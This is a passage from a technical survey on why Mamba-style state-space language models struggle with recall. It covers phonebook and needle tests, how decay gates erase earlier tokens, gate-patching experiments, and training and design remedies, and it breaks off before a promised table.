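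Shuffling the words of the passage made both kinds of model less accurate, especially Mamba. At a length of 300, the largest Mamba copied no shuffled passage correctly. A model can fill gaps in ordinary prose from its knowledge of the language, as Hossain and colleagues' decoder did, but shuffling removes much of that help. A copying test on natural text can therefore overstate how much a model has stored.

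### Looking up a phone number

Few uses require copying the whole text. In the phonebook test, a model has to retrieve only one entry, but the question comes last, so Mamba's state has to keep every entry until then. Jelassi and colleagues listed random names and numbers in lines such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777", gave two example questions with answers, and then asked for one more number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model again outperformed the largest Mamba model.

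Pythia and Mamba came from different developers, so differences in training could have contributed. Waleffe and colleagues removed this doubt by training 8-billion-parameter models themselves, with the same data and the same training settings. These are the results after 1.1 trillion tokens:

| | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five common-sense and science benchmarks | 67.9% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
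| MMLU, choosing a letter | 46.3% | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| MMLU, without listed options | 39.2% | 39.3% | 38.2% |
| Phone book | near 100% up to 4,096 tokens | errors beyond about 500 tokens | errors beyond about 500 tokens |

MMLU is a large set of exam questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25 percent. Both Mamba models did little better than that when the prompt listed the options and the model had to answer with a letter. In the other format, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option text to which it assigns the highest probability. All three models scored about the same in that format. Waleffe and colleagues concluded that the Mamba models had the same knowledge but struggled to connect an answer in the prompt with its letter.

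More training nearly closed that gap. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 48.7 percent on the letter format, against the Transformer's 50.1. Across 12 common benchmarks, it averaged 54.7 to the Transformer's 53.2. But it still failed the phonebook test, so a good average on such benchmarks is poor evidence of recall.

The wrong phone numbers often had several digits in the correct places, which Waleffe and colleagues call fuzzy memory. Scoring only complete numbers hides this partial recall, because a model that gets each of ten digits right 90 percent of the time, independently, returns the whole number correctly only 35 percent of the time. A per-digit score has to be compared with chance, since a random ten-digit number matches one digit on average. A nearly correct number shows that the state kept some information about the entry.

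### Putting the question first

If the prompt names the person before the phone book begins, the state needs to hold only one phone number. *Beyond State Capacity* argues that a full state therefore can't explain a model's failure in this order. The 8-billion-parameter Mamba models of Waleffe and colleagues did better with the question first, but they still made errors on phone books shorter than the 4,096-token sequences they were trained on.

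Small models trained on the task itself behave differently. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a string of letters and a short sequence from it, and asked for the letters that came next in the string. When the sequence came after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than the 30 tokens it had trained on. When the sequence came first, Mamba was perfect on longer strings too and beat some of the Transformers.

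A Mamba model can therefore learn to search for a known key while it reads, but general training on text doesn't reliably teach it to do so for phone books. Waleffe and colleagues expected further training on phone books to help. Running the test with the question before the phone book and then after it can help diagnose a model. If the model fails only when the question comes last, the result is consistent with a full state, but failure in both orders needs another explanation.

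### What a needle test can show

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model reads a long text with a fact hidden in it and must recall that fact at the end. With a single needle, this is close to the induction task on which Gu and Dao's tiny Mamba still had perfect accuracy at a million tokens. In both, the state has to keep only one item, which tends to look different from the filler. A phone book with 70 entries requires the model to store 70 items that all look equally important.

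Harder versions of the needle test add more needles or more keys. RULER, a set of 13 long-context tests that Waleffe and colleagues used, has eight needle tests and other tasks such as following a chain of variables and finding the most common words. A score from a set like this is hard to interpret without knowing which versions the set includes.

A model can pass MQAR and still fail a needle-in-a-haystack test. Boesch and Wee's DeltaNet model, which used decay and a short convolution, recalled 32 pairs with 98 percent accuracy on MQAR. When they trained the same design on texts with only four pairs, followed by distractors and then a question, it scored between 1.8 and 1.9 percent, no better than the 1.9 percent expected from guessing. Mamba-2 did no better, while a two-layer attention model scored 100 percent.

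Four pairs are far too few to fill the state. The scores were also as low at 64 tokens as at 256, so gradual fading with distance doesn't explain them. Boesch and Wee traced the failure to the models' training.

### Recall in real documents and the limits of perplexity

Questions about real documents come closest to ordinary use, but a model can answer some of them from general knowledge. One check is to ask the questions without the document and discard those the model still answers correctly. It also helps to group the results by document length. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short encyclopedia passages, Jelassi and colleagues found that Mamba and Pythia, both with 2.8 billion parameters, were about equal on short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster on longer ones. They used only 50 questions at each length, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

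Recall can also be measured on plain text, without any questions. Arora and colleagues measured it on recall tokens, the ones that complete a rare pairing from earlier in the text, as in their "Tim Rice" example. A pairing counted as rare if it had appeared at most 1,250 times in training, which excludes phrases like "of the" that any model knows by heart. The perplexities of their smaller models show how strongly the gap between attention and the older attention-free designs was concentrated in these tokens:

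| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 125M parameters | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena, 158M | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV, 169M | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |

Hyena and RWKV were slightly better than attention on non-recall tokens. Making the models larger didn't eliminate their deficit in recall. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on recall tokens, while a Hyena model 20 times its size had a perplexity of 3.43.

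To test whether recall explained the gap, Arora and colleagues added attention to three layers of an attention-free model with about 360 million parameters, but applied it only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the 9.44 of a full attention model. When they applied the added attention at random tokens instead, perplexity rose to 12.94.

Good perplexity is weak evidence of recall. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error per token. In the same figures, Hyena's error on recall tokens is higher than attention's by ln(5.00/2.16), or 0.84. Since these tokens are 6.4 percent of the text, the difference adds only 0.064 × 0.84 = 0.054 to the average error, which raises overall perplexity by about 5.5 percent. A model with equally poor recall could still match attention's overall perplexity if its perplexity on all other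 tokens were about 6 percent lower than attention's.

Mamba models do hide a deficit in this way. The ones that lost to Pythia at copying and phonebook lookup generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia models of the same size. Rochau found the same pattern in language models of about 500 million parameters, each trained once on the same 2 billion tokens:

| | Perplexity | Average of six recall tasks | Needle tests |
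|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 23.2 | 25.0% | 56.8% |
| Mamba | 22.2 | 14.8% | 19.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 21.7 | 15.8% | 35.8% |

The attention model was the worst at predicting text but the best at recall. Most of its lead on the six tasks came from two that involve extracting facts from documents. It was trained with settings meant for the Mamba models, which may explain some of its higher perplexity. Its lead in recall is more convincing because it came despite those settings.

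## Checking whether the gates erase earlier tokens

When a model scores poorly on recall, the decay factors may have erased the fact from the state before the question came. The score doesn't show whether this happened, but anyone who can run the model can check fairly easily by recording its gates and computing the retention from them.

### How fast a token's influence falls

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that a token's influence within one layer falls at least exponentially with distance. They measured influence as a derivative, meaning how much the output at token t changes when the input at token s changes slightly. If every decay factor lies strictly between 0 and 1, and $A_{max}$ is the largest of them, then

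$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| \le c\,e^{-\kappa(t-s)}$$

where c is a constant and κ is proportional to $\ln(1/A_{max})$. The bound holds because retention is a product of decay factors, none of them above $A_{max}$.

How much the decay matters depends on its rate. A decay factor of 0.9 halves an item's weight in the state about every 7 tokens, 0.99 every 69, and 0.9999 every 6,900. Even with selection, the gates stay above some positive minimum for fixed weights and a bounded range of inputs, so their sum grows without limit as the text gets longer. Huang and colleagues' condition for a permanent trace therefore fails in the long run, although a model may come close enough to meeting it on texts of practical length.

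*Sessa* expresses this as a condition on the gates. To carry a fact across a gap, the layer needs a long "preserve corridor" in which the gate Δ stays near zero. If the average gate over every relevant gap stays above some positive number c, the layer fails to carry the fact, because a state entry with decay rate A retains at most $e^{-|A|ck}$ of an item after k tokens. With A = −1, keeping half of an item across 100,000 tokens requires an average gate below 0.000007.

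Wang and colleagues found that, in trained Mamba models of several sizes, the logarithm of the influence fell almost linearly with distance. It did so before training too, so the pattern doesn't come from the training text alone.

They also tested for the effect in models' behaviour. In a needle test, they hid a deliberately false statement in a long document, so that a model couldn't answer from general knowledge. Mistral-7B, a Transformer, retrieved the statement about equally well from any position, while Mamba-Codestral-7B did worse the closer it was to the beginning. In another test, small models received an image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels and classified it after the last one. Random noise on the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4 to 12.6 percent, but the same noise on the first 32 cut it only to 65.8. Noise at the start hurt a Transformer more, cutting its accuracy from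 58.0 to 44.7 percent, compared with 53.5 for noise at the end. Decay would produce Mamba's bias toward recent input, but neither test measures the gates, and other mechanisms can produce the same bias.

### A narrow range of decay factors, and a repair

Slowing the decay everywhere may not be a cure. A state that hardly fades is close to a running total, which changes little from one token to the next. Wang and colleagues argue that stacking such layers makes the representations of different tokens increasingly alike, which they call over-smoothing. Their theorem limits the largest difference between two states to $1 - A_{min}^{T-1}$ times the largest difference between two inputs, where $A_{min}$ is the smallest decay factor and T is the length of the text. This bound is weak. For 1,000 tokens and $A_{min}$ = 0.99, the factor is 0.99996, so the states could differ almost as much as the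 inputs.

Across layers, token representations became similar faster in a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba than in a Transformer of the same size. When trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, Mamba models with more than 48 layers predicted text worse than those with 16 layers.

A channel could avoid both problems if some of its state entries decayed very slowly and others very fast. Trained channels mostly don't do this. In over 60 percent of them, the largest and smallest decay factors differed by less than 0.5.

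The repair, called polarization, forces the spread. In each channel, Wang and colleagues fixed the decay factor of the first state entry at 1 and that of the last at 0, and left the others free to learn. The first entry never fades, and the last holds only the current token. They then trained small Mamba models on associative recall:

| Fixed entries | Layers | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
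| None | 2 | 98.4% | 81.8% | 36.0% |
| None | 4 | 99.2% | 82.1% | 33.5% |
| One that never fades | 2 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 56.4% |
| One that resets | 2 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 36.6% |
| One that resets | 4 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| Both | 2 | 99.2% | 95.5% | 54.7% |
| Both | 4 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 81.6% |

With two layers, the whole gain comes from the permanent entry. With four layers, the resetting entry helps on its own, and both together raise recall of 256 pairs from 33.5 to 81.6 percent. No four-layer model was tested with only the permanent entry, so it is unclear how much each entry contributes to that last gain. The repair changes only decay factors, so the gains are good evidence that decay was limiting recall in these models. They don't show that a permanent entry is safe on long texts, where it would also accumulate all the filler the layer writes to it.

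Das and Zhu describe the same two problems and the same repair in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, which appears on the 2026 website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In their abstract, they credit polarization to "the authors" and report no new measurements, so the piece reads as a commentary on the 2025 paper and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

### First and last items survive better than the middle

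In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) tested how recall depends on an item's position in a list, using two pretrained models, Falcon Mamba 7B and Mamba 1.4B. They gave the models lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Todd. Henry likes Victor", then a prompt such as "Mike likes", and tested each position with 50 different lists. Accuracy was high for the first and last statements and lowest in the middle. Psychologists call these effects primacy and recency when they occur in human memory. If all stored items simply faded with time, the first statements would always be the hardest to recall.

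To explain primacy, Airlangga and colleagues searched for channels whose state decays slowly. They calculated each state entry's retention of the first token by multiplying the decay factors from the second token to the end of the list. They classed a channel as long-term if more than 70 percent of its entries had a retention of at least 0.7. Layer 17 of Falcon Mamba had an unusually large number of these channels.

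They then disabled the long-term channels in the three layers that had the most of them. They did this by setting the decay factors to zero while the model read the first statement, which erased whatever those channels had stored up to that point. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply, whereas disabling an equal number of random channels had little effect. In Mamba 1.4B, they had to disable channels in more layers to get a strong effect. The drop in that model was smaller with 32 statements, probably because it already recalled the first statement poorly. This is evidence that recall depends on a small set of long-term channels, though they identified those channels from a single input text.

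Placing random tokens between the list and the question weakened the recency effect. Accuracy fell at every position, but especially for the last statements, as one would expect if recalling them depended on entries that fade faster.

The dip in the middle needs another explanation. Within any one state entry, the first statement goes through all the decay that a middle statement does, and more. If the model still recalls the first one, decay alone can't have removed the middle one from that entry. The layer may have written the middle one more weakly, written it only to faster channels, or mixed it with its neighbours. In line with this, starting layer 31's state from random numbers instead of zeros raised recall of the middle statements, with no change to the gates.

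The dip was deeper when every statement used the same verb. Airlangga and colleagues attribute this to the gates, but their measurements don't show whether the gates are the cause. In artificial sequences, frequent repetition made Δ smaller. A smaller Δ makes the state decay more slowly but also adds less of each new token to it, which could be why the model recalls the middle statements poorly.

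### Strong decay favours memorised answers

Decay also affects what a model learns. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Importance of Gating* that strong decay at the start of training steers a model towards answers memorised in its weights, even when its state has room for the answers in the text.

The theoretical task allows both routes. There are P keys, each with a usual label of +1 or −1. Every training text lists some keys with their labels, followed by a question about the label of one of them. The generator flips each label with probability ε before listing it, and the correct answer is the label as listed. If ε is 0.1, a model that knows every key's usual label can ignore the text and be right 90 percent of the time, but it has to read the text to get a perfect score.

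The model is a simplified Mamba-2 head with the same decay at every token. Let α be the retention of the listed label when the question arrives. The output combines two learned quantities: u, the strength of the key's usual label in the weights, and v, the weight on the label read from the state. The score for the correct answer is

$$z = \pm(1+\alpha)\,u + \alpha\,v$$

with a plus sign if the listed label is the usual one and a minus sign if it is flipped. The key contributes 1 + α because it occurs twice, once in the question at full strength and once, faded, in the state.

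Training starts with u and v at zero. At that moment, averaged over the flips, they grow at the rates

$$\dot u = \frac{(1+\alpha)(1-2\varepsilon)}{2P}, \qquad \dot v = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

The 1/P is there because a key's own weight improves only when that key comes up, while every question trains v. The factor 1 − 2ε is the share of usual labels minus the share of flipped ones, which push u the wrong way. To see how fast each route improves the score, multiply the first rate by 1 + α and the second by α. Their ratio is

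$$\frac{\text{growth from reading}}{\text{growth from memorising}} = \frac{P\,\alpha^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)(1+\alpha)^2}$$

Fading holds back reading twice, since a weak label slows the learning of v and then weakens its effect on the output. The two routes are level when the ratio is 1. For small α, the factor (1 + α)² is close to 1, which leaves

$$\alpha^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{P}}$$

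For P = 100 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is $\sqrt{0.8/100}$, or about 0.09 (0.098 without the approximation). Reading gets the head start if more than about 9 percent of the label remains when the question arrives. With a decay factor of 0.9 per token, retention falls below that level after 23 tokens, and with 0.99 after 240. With 10,000 keys, the threshold drops to 0.009 because there are more keys to memorise.

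A model that starts by memorising can still learn to read the text later. Under a simplified version of the training equations, Tong and colleagues found that the time this takes grows as

$$T \propto \frac{1}{\alpha\,\log(1/\alpha)}$$

where α is the retention at the start of training. Going from α = 0.001 to α = 0.000001 makes the wait about 500 times longer. At a decay factor of 0.9, those two values correspond to distances of 66 and 131 tokens, so a fact twice as far away could take 500 times as long to learn to use.

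Training could shorten the wait by weakening the decay, but in this model, decay that starts out strong changes very slowly. The update to α contains the factor $(\alpha \ln \alpha)^2$, which is at most 0.135 and is only 0.00005 at α = 0.001.

### Why some forgetting helps

With no decay, every other item in the text stays at full strength too. Tong and colleagues analysed this case with random keys of length d and random labels, which leave nothing to memorise. If a text lists ℓ keys and nothing fades, the chance of a wrong answer is about

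$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell-1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the same function as in Koren and colleagues' recall formula. For d = 128, the error is 2 percent with 33 listed keys, 16 percent with 129 and 36 percent with 1,025. Guessing gives 50 percent. The distractors add up as noise while the signal stays the same.

Decay limits both the noise and how far back the model can recall. Let τ be the number of tokens after which 37 percent of an item remains. In a very long text, roughly τ distractors still matter, regardless of the total. The signal from k tokens back has strength $e^{-k/\tau}$ and must exceed noise of about $\sqrt{\tau/d}$, so the reachable distance grows like τ log(d/τ), as long as τ is much smaller than d.

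Their exact error formula makes it possible to see what happens outside that range as well. For keys of length d = 1,000 and an error of at most 16 percent, it gives:

| τ | Reachable distance |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 27 tokens |
| 100 | 150 |
| 500 | 347 |
| 1,000 | 348 |
| 2,000 | 1 |

Slowing the decay at first lets the layer recall items from further back, but slowing it more stops helping and eventually creates so much noise that even the most recent items are lost. The best setting depends on the length of the keys and on how much distracting material the layer stores. The theory also assumes the same decay at every token, whereas a trained Mamba layer can keep its gate nearly shut on irrelevant tokens.

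### From theory to trained models

Tong and colleagues then trained full 24-layer Mamba-2 models. The training texts listed up to 512 pairs from a fixed dictionary of 10,000, with eight tokens in each key and each value. The generator altered each token of a value with probability 0.1, so a model that had memorised the dictionary would get a whole value right 43 percent of the time ($0.9^8$). The questions covered the first tenth of the list, far from the end of the text.

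With Mamba-2's default starting values, the models never got past memorisation in 100,000 training steps. When Tong and colleagues started them with weaker decay, the models learned to read the values from the text and reached perfect accuracy. The time they took to do this rose roughly linearly with the initial decay rate. The paper's definition of α implies a much steeper rise, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect better than it supports the formula.

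Gu and Dao's early tests found that the starting values of A hardly affected perplexity, but these results show that those values can greatly affect recall. The earlier *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) also supports this. Its method starts a Mamba layer close to linear attention, which Tong and colleagues describe as essentially switching off the gating at the start. Initializing just one layer of an eight-layer model this way brought large improvements on every synthetic task tried.

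Models that had started with stronger decay had the advantage instead when the questions were about the last tenth of the list and the lists grew to as many as 2,048 pairs, four times the training maximum.

A further task required a four-layer Mamba-2 to choose a logical rule from a list and answer with the rule's four-digit name. Tong and colleagues tested for memorisation by leaving the right rule out of the text, and for reading by including it under a new name. Models with stronger decay kept giving memorised names for longer and were slower to pick up new ones. In a version with lists of up to 8 rules in training and 128 in testing, the models with stronger decay kept working on the long lists, while those with weak decay got worse.

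In that last experiment, the gates stayed close to where they started. After 200,000 steps, the median τ had gone from 297 tokens to 315 in one case and from 17 to 14 in another, and had stayed at 0.2 in a third. But gates don't always stay near their starting values. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* reports on single-layer models trained to copy 4,096 random tokens. Two of them, which had one decay factor per head as in Mamba-2, ended up with half-lives of roughly 200,000 tokens and over a billion tokens. Training can evidently produce gates that forget almost nothing when the task directly rewards keeping everything.

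The most realistic experiment used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model reads a request and a list of software tools, then must write a correct call to one of them. Tong and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-2 already trained on 300 billion tokens, multiplied its decay rates by a constant, and trained it further on tool calls with up to 24 tools listed. The most relevant tool usually came first, so the model had to remember it while reading all the others.

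Weaker decay gave moderately higher accuracy and fewer hallucinated calls (well-formed calls to tools that weren't in the list). Some models with weaker decay did better than the one that kept the decay learned in pretraining. Unlike in the synthetic tasks, the strength of the decay made no visible difference to how well the models handled longer lists. Weak decay may therefore do less harm in practice than in theory, at least over the lengths tested.

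### What to measure in a given model

The most direct check is to run the model on a text where it fails, record Δ at every token between the fact and the question, and compute the retention $e^{A\sum\Delta}$ for each state entry. The full distribution is more informative than the average, because a few slow channels may carry the fact, as they did in Falcon Mamba. If retention is close to zero in every entry of every layer, decay has very probably erased the fact, unless a higher layer read it along the way and stored it again. If retention is high in many entries, the problem is more likely to be how the layer wrote the fact or how it tries to read it.

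A rough version needs only the weights. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DASC*, replaced the token-dependent part of the gate with one typical value and calculated how many tokens it takes for 99.9 percent of an item to fade. They did this for three large hybrid models, whose recurrent layers have decay gates similar to Mamba's:

| Model | Median decay factor per token | Tokens until 0.1% is left | Rank correlation with measured decay |
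|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 0.969 | 219 | 0.80 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.942 | 116 | 0.90 |
| Kimi-Linear | 0.471 | 9 | 0.86 |

The third column is derived from the second. The correlations are high enough to find the slowest heads and channels quickly, but they apply only to the ranking, so the token counts are approximate. A low token count isn't always a problem in a hybrid model. When Yu and colleagues set the stored recurrent states of Qwen3-Next and Kimi-Linear to zero, accuracy on a simple needle test changed by at most one point, because the attention layers still held the needle.

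The other test measures accuracy by distance. It keeps the number of stored facts the same and moves one of them further from the question, to see whether accuracy falls along with the measured retention. Accuracy alone can mislead. In the copying experiments, DeltaNet has no decay gate but still copied the last eighth of the text more accurately (92.9 percent) than the first (87.6 percent), because its rule for replacing old values also favours recent items. A model with a separate gate for each key channel scored almost the same on the first eighth (65.9 percent) and the last (67.7 percent), although 31 percent of its channels lost half their content in less than one token. Those channels were useless for storage at any distance, so they lowered accuracy throughout the text.

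Turning off decay in a trained model, by setting every decay factor to 1, only sometimes shows whether decay was hurting accuracy. In the two copying models with very long half-lives, this changed nothing, so decay wasn't reducing their accuracy. In the model that scored about 67 percent overall, the same change reduced accuracy to 58 percent, and in another with even more fast-fading channels, accuracy fell from 48.5 to 0.4 percent. The rest of each network had adapted to the erasure, so removing it lowered accuracy even though the erasure was wasting much of the state. A fair test of models like these requires retraining them with weaker decay from the start.

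## Checking whether the gates recognise what to keep

A fact can be too weak to recall even if little of it has decayed, because the layer may have written it no more strongly than hundreds of similar entries. In a phone-book task, putting the question before the list is a good way to check for this problem, because the state then needs to hold only one entry.

Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, relate this to the older problem of finding what two lists have in common. A program that reads from left to right has to store the whole first list before it can check the second, so the memory it needs depends on the length of the first list. If the question comes first, that list is a single name. The small recurrent models they trained on such lists were more accurate when the shorter list came first, especially models with small states.

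The saving from asking first depends on the gates. Suppose the prompt asks for B and then continues "A 6 B 3 C 7". The selection gate should be nearly shut at the 6 and the 7 and wide open at the 3. If it opens equally at all three digits, the state fills up with the whole list and asking first saves almost nothing.

### One word that marks the entry

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz examined the gates of two Mamba-2 models on this task. One was the 8-billion-parameter model that Waleffe and colleagues had found to make errors even with the question first. The other was Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter model tuned for writing code. Each prompt gave the target name twice, listed entries such as "John Doe: 3948874628", and then asked for the target's number. Most tests used 150 entries for the 8-billion-parameter model and 400 for Codestral-Mamba, which was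 more accurate and needed a harder test. At perhaps 16 tokens per entry, 150 entries come to about 2,400 tokens, well within the larger model's 4,096-token training length.

A second version of each prompt put the word "target" in front of the wanted entry and changed nothing else. On long phone books, this flag more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew, but much more slowly. With the flag, the model doesn't need to match each name against one it may have read thousands of tokens earlier.

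Yarden and colleagues then tested whether the ordinary prompt left the answer out of the state or only made it hard to read. They trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the state of each layer after the wanted entry. For this test they replaced the numbers with 20 professions, so that a probe had only 20 possible answers. When the entry had a flag, the probes recovered the right profession more reliably and from considerably earlier layers. The flag therefore affects what the layers store. It also made the gates separate the wanted digits from the others more strongly and in earlier layers.

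### Changing the gates directly

To test whether better gates cause better recall or only accompany it, Yarden and colleagues ran each prompt with and without the flag and recorded the gate values at the ten digits of the wanted number. They then ran the unflagged prompt again with the flagged values in place of its own, a technique called patching. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the flagged prompt to the unflagged level. In the larger model, which has 56 layers of 128 heads, each swap replaces 71,680 gate values, less than half a percent of those in a 2,400-token prompt.

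They also multiplied the original gates at those ten digits by a constant. With a suitable factor, they could push accuracy close to 100 percent or close to zero. For a factor k, the update becomes

$$h_t = e^{k\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + k\Delta_t B_t x_t$$

This writes each digit k times as strongly but also makes older content fade faster, including the earlier digits of the same number. If A = −1 and the original gate is 0.01 at every digit, the first digit has a strength of $0.01k\,e^{-0.09k}$ once the layer has read all ten:

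| Factor k | First digit | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.50 |

In this example, a moderate factor strengthens the whole number, while a very large one mostly preserves the last digits. The near-perfect recall of all ten digits suggests that the heads holding them decay slowly enough to keep the earlier ones, or that different heads hold different digits.

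Scaling shows that these models can keep a number through the rest of the phone book and output it at the end, provided the layers write it strongly enough. It isn't a remedy, though, because the experimenters had to give the program the positions of the wanted digits.

### Why the signal comes late

The gates in an ordinary prompt have little to go on. In layer ℓ, the gate at token t depends on a single vector, $u_t^{(\ell)}$, which contains the token's own embedding $e_t$ and whatever the lower layers have added at that position. Leaving out normalisation,

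$$u_t^{(\ell)} = e_t + \sum_{k<\ell} o_t^{(k)}$$

where $o_t^{(k)}$ is the output of layer k. In the first layer the sum is empty, so every 3 in the phone book gets exactly the same gate, whichever entry it belongs to.

In Mamba-2, the short convolution doesn't change this because it doesn't act on Δ, as the block's equations in *MatMamba* (2024) show. In the original Mamba, the gate can also respond to the three tokens before the current one. Those would include the B in "B 3", but not a name ten digits back or a question at the start of the prompt.

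Before a gate can favour the right digits, the layers below it have to combine the parts of a name, compare the result with the name in the question, and pass the outcome to the digits. A layer may well hold the question's name in its own state, but that state affects only the layer's output, so the comparison can't influence a gate until the next layer up.

Yarden and colleagues measured how many layers this takes by training probes on the vector of each entry's last digit to tell the wanted entry from all the others. With the flag, the probes could do so after one or two layers, while without it they kept improving for nearly ten. Probes trained on the gate values lagged behind. In both versions, they began to separate the entries at about the layer where the vectors first showed the difference, but this ability took roughly ten layers to develop.

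To find out which layers mattered for recall, they repeated the patching with the gates of layer 1 only, then layers 1 and 2, and so on up to the top. Accuracy improved in small steps across the early and middle layers, and patching the later layers added little. They then patched the digits' whole vectors, which corrects B and C along with the gate, and saw much the same pattern. This suggests that the gate was probably the main fault in those layers.

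Without a flag, the last digit of the wanted number at first has a vector and gates much like those of the same digit in any other entry. By about the tenth layer, its vector clearly marks it as part of the wanted entry. The vector already carries this information in the layers where a stronger write would help recall most, but the gates in the earlier of those layers still respond poorly to it. The gates don't respond well until several layers higher. By then, the layers below have already written the digit as if it were just another number, and they can't correct this because each layer processes a token only once.

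Higher layers have their own states and could store the digit there if their gates were set well. The patching results suggest that these layers do little of the storing in the two models tested here. That reflects how the trained models divide the task, not a limit on every Mamba model.

### What the interventions leave open

The swaps worked in both directions, which is strong evidence that the gates at those ten digits control the outcome, but weaker evidence that capacity plays no part. Both the flagged gate values and the scaling factors carry the information about which entry to keep, and a stronger write would also help a number stand out in a state crowded with distractors. Yarden and colleagues did not change the gates at the distractors. One entry needs very little capacity, but a model that stores all 150 can still run short, so a larger state might raise accuracy without making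 the gates more selective.

Yarden and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in probes, which may find information that the model never uses. Comparing the probes with the gates is still informative, because both start with a linear projection of the same vector. If a probe can pick out the wanted digit in some layer, some set of gate weights could do so in the same layer. The design therefore doesn't force the gates to pick out the digit later than the probes do. The delay comes from the weights that training produced, perhaps because a gate has to work for every kind of text, while a probe is trained for a single task.

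The design forces some delay before that, because the comparison has to happen in a lower layer than the gate that uses it, but it doesn't obviously require ten layers.

The tests covered random names and numbers in two Mamba-2 models. Ordinary documents may offer more clues to what matters, or may require subtler judgment than matching a name. The original Mamba is a separate case because of its convolution and per-channel gates. Yarden and colleagues expect similar behaviour in Mamba-3, but found the available models too small to do the task reliably.

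### Training or design

There is evidence that both training and the gate's limited input contribute to the bottleneck. *Beyond State Capacity* leaves open which contributes more, although its limitations section calls the bottleneck architectural.

Training can teach a gate to favour relevant tokens when the token itself shows whether it is relevant. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) proves this for a simplified one-layer model, in which the gate learns to favour the tokens that indicate the correct class. In a phone book, though, the same digit is useful in one entry and useless in another, so the proof applies only once lower layers have marked the difference.

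A more direct test changes the training but keeps the gate design. In *Birdie*, Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024) tried this with Hawk, a recurrent model that also computes its gates from the current token. They suspected that next-token prediction gives a model too little practice at recall, since nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one. Their training mix added tasks such as copying a whole text or restoring shuffled words. One task built query-first recall into pretraining. The prompt gave the words on either side of a passage, then the full text, and the model had to return the passage.

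Hawk models with 1.4 billion parameters were trained either on a mix of objectives or only on next-token prediction, then briefly tuned on phone books. When tested on 1,024 phone books of 750 to 800 entries each, the models trained on the mix found a single number every time, while those trained only on next-token prediction did poorly. Accuracy fell when the prompt asked for up to 32 numbers at once. Token-based gates therefore don't rule out reliable lookup at this length, but the Hawk result doesn't show whether Mamba-2 would improve as much.

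The full method also changed the design, since half of the layers could read the prompt backwards as well as forwards. A forward-only version still did far better on phone books than next-token training. On questions about encyclopedia passages, where the question came last, the backward reading mattered more:

| Hawk's training | Replies containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 16.6% |
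| New mix, forward only | 27.2% |
| New mix, with backward reading | 55.8% |

Backward reading can add information about the question to the representations of the passage's words, which higher layers can then use to select what to keep. Better training helped even without backward reading, but most of the gain on this test came with it.

### Gates that depend on the state

A gate could also take the layer's own state as input, as the gates of older recurrent networks did. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Selective State Space Models*, illustrate the need with the number "111.11". If the task is to round it, the digits before the point matter more than those after, but a gate computed from the token alone treats every 1 alike. Their model, COFFEE, computes the gate from the previous state. For one state entry with A = −1, it becomes

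$$g_t = \sigma(w\,h_{t-1}), \qquad h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

This is the classical gated update again, except that $g_t$ now depends on the old state instead of the current token.

*Where Should a Gate Look?* (Zattra, Baggio and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, proves that such a gate can solve the simple induction task with a state of just one number. In this task, the model must return whatever followed one fixed trigger. Here is a version for the sequence "A 6 B 3 C 7 B", with B as the trigger, w = 1, and invented numbers for the tokens. The state starts at −10.

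| Token | Its number | Gate | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | 0.00005 | −10.0 |
| 6 | −20 | 0.00005 | −10.0 |
| B | 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 35.3 |
| 3 | −30 | 1.0 | −30.0 |
| C | −60 | almost 0 | −30.0 |
| 7 | −40 | almost 0 | −30.0 |
| B | 1,000,000 | almost 0 | −30.0 |

The first B is large enough to push the state above zero even through a nearly closed gate. The positive state opens the gate for the 3, which makes the state strongly negative and so closes the gate again. The final state is −30, which represents 3. If the gate were computed only from the token, the 3 would get the same gate whether or not a B came before it. Zattra and colleagues prove that no such layer can solve every case if its state is a single number and its decay factors are between −1 and 1, even with three possible tokens and sequences of five.

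The advantage carried over to larger layers, though it depended on the task. These are averages over three training runs, with eight state entries per channel:

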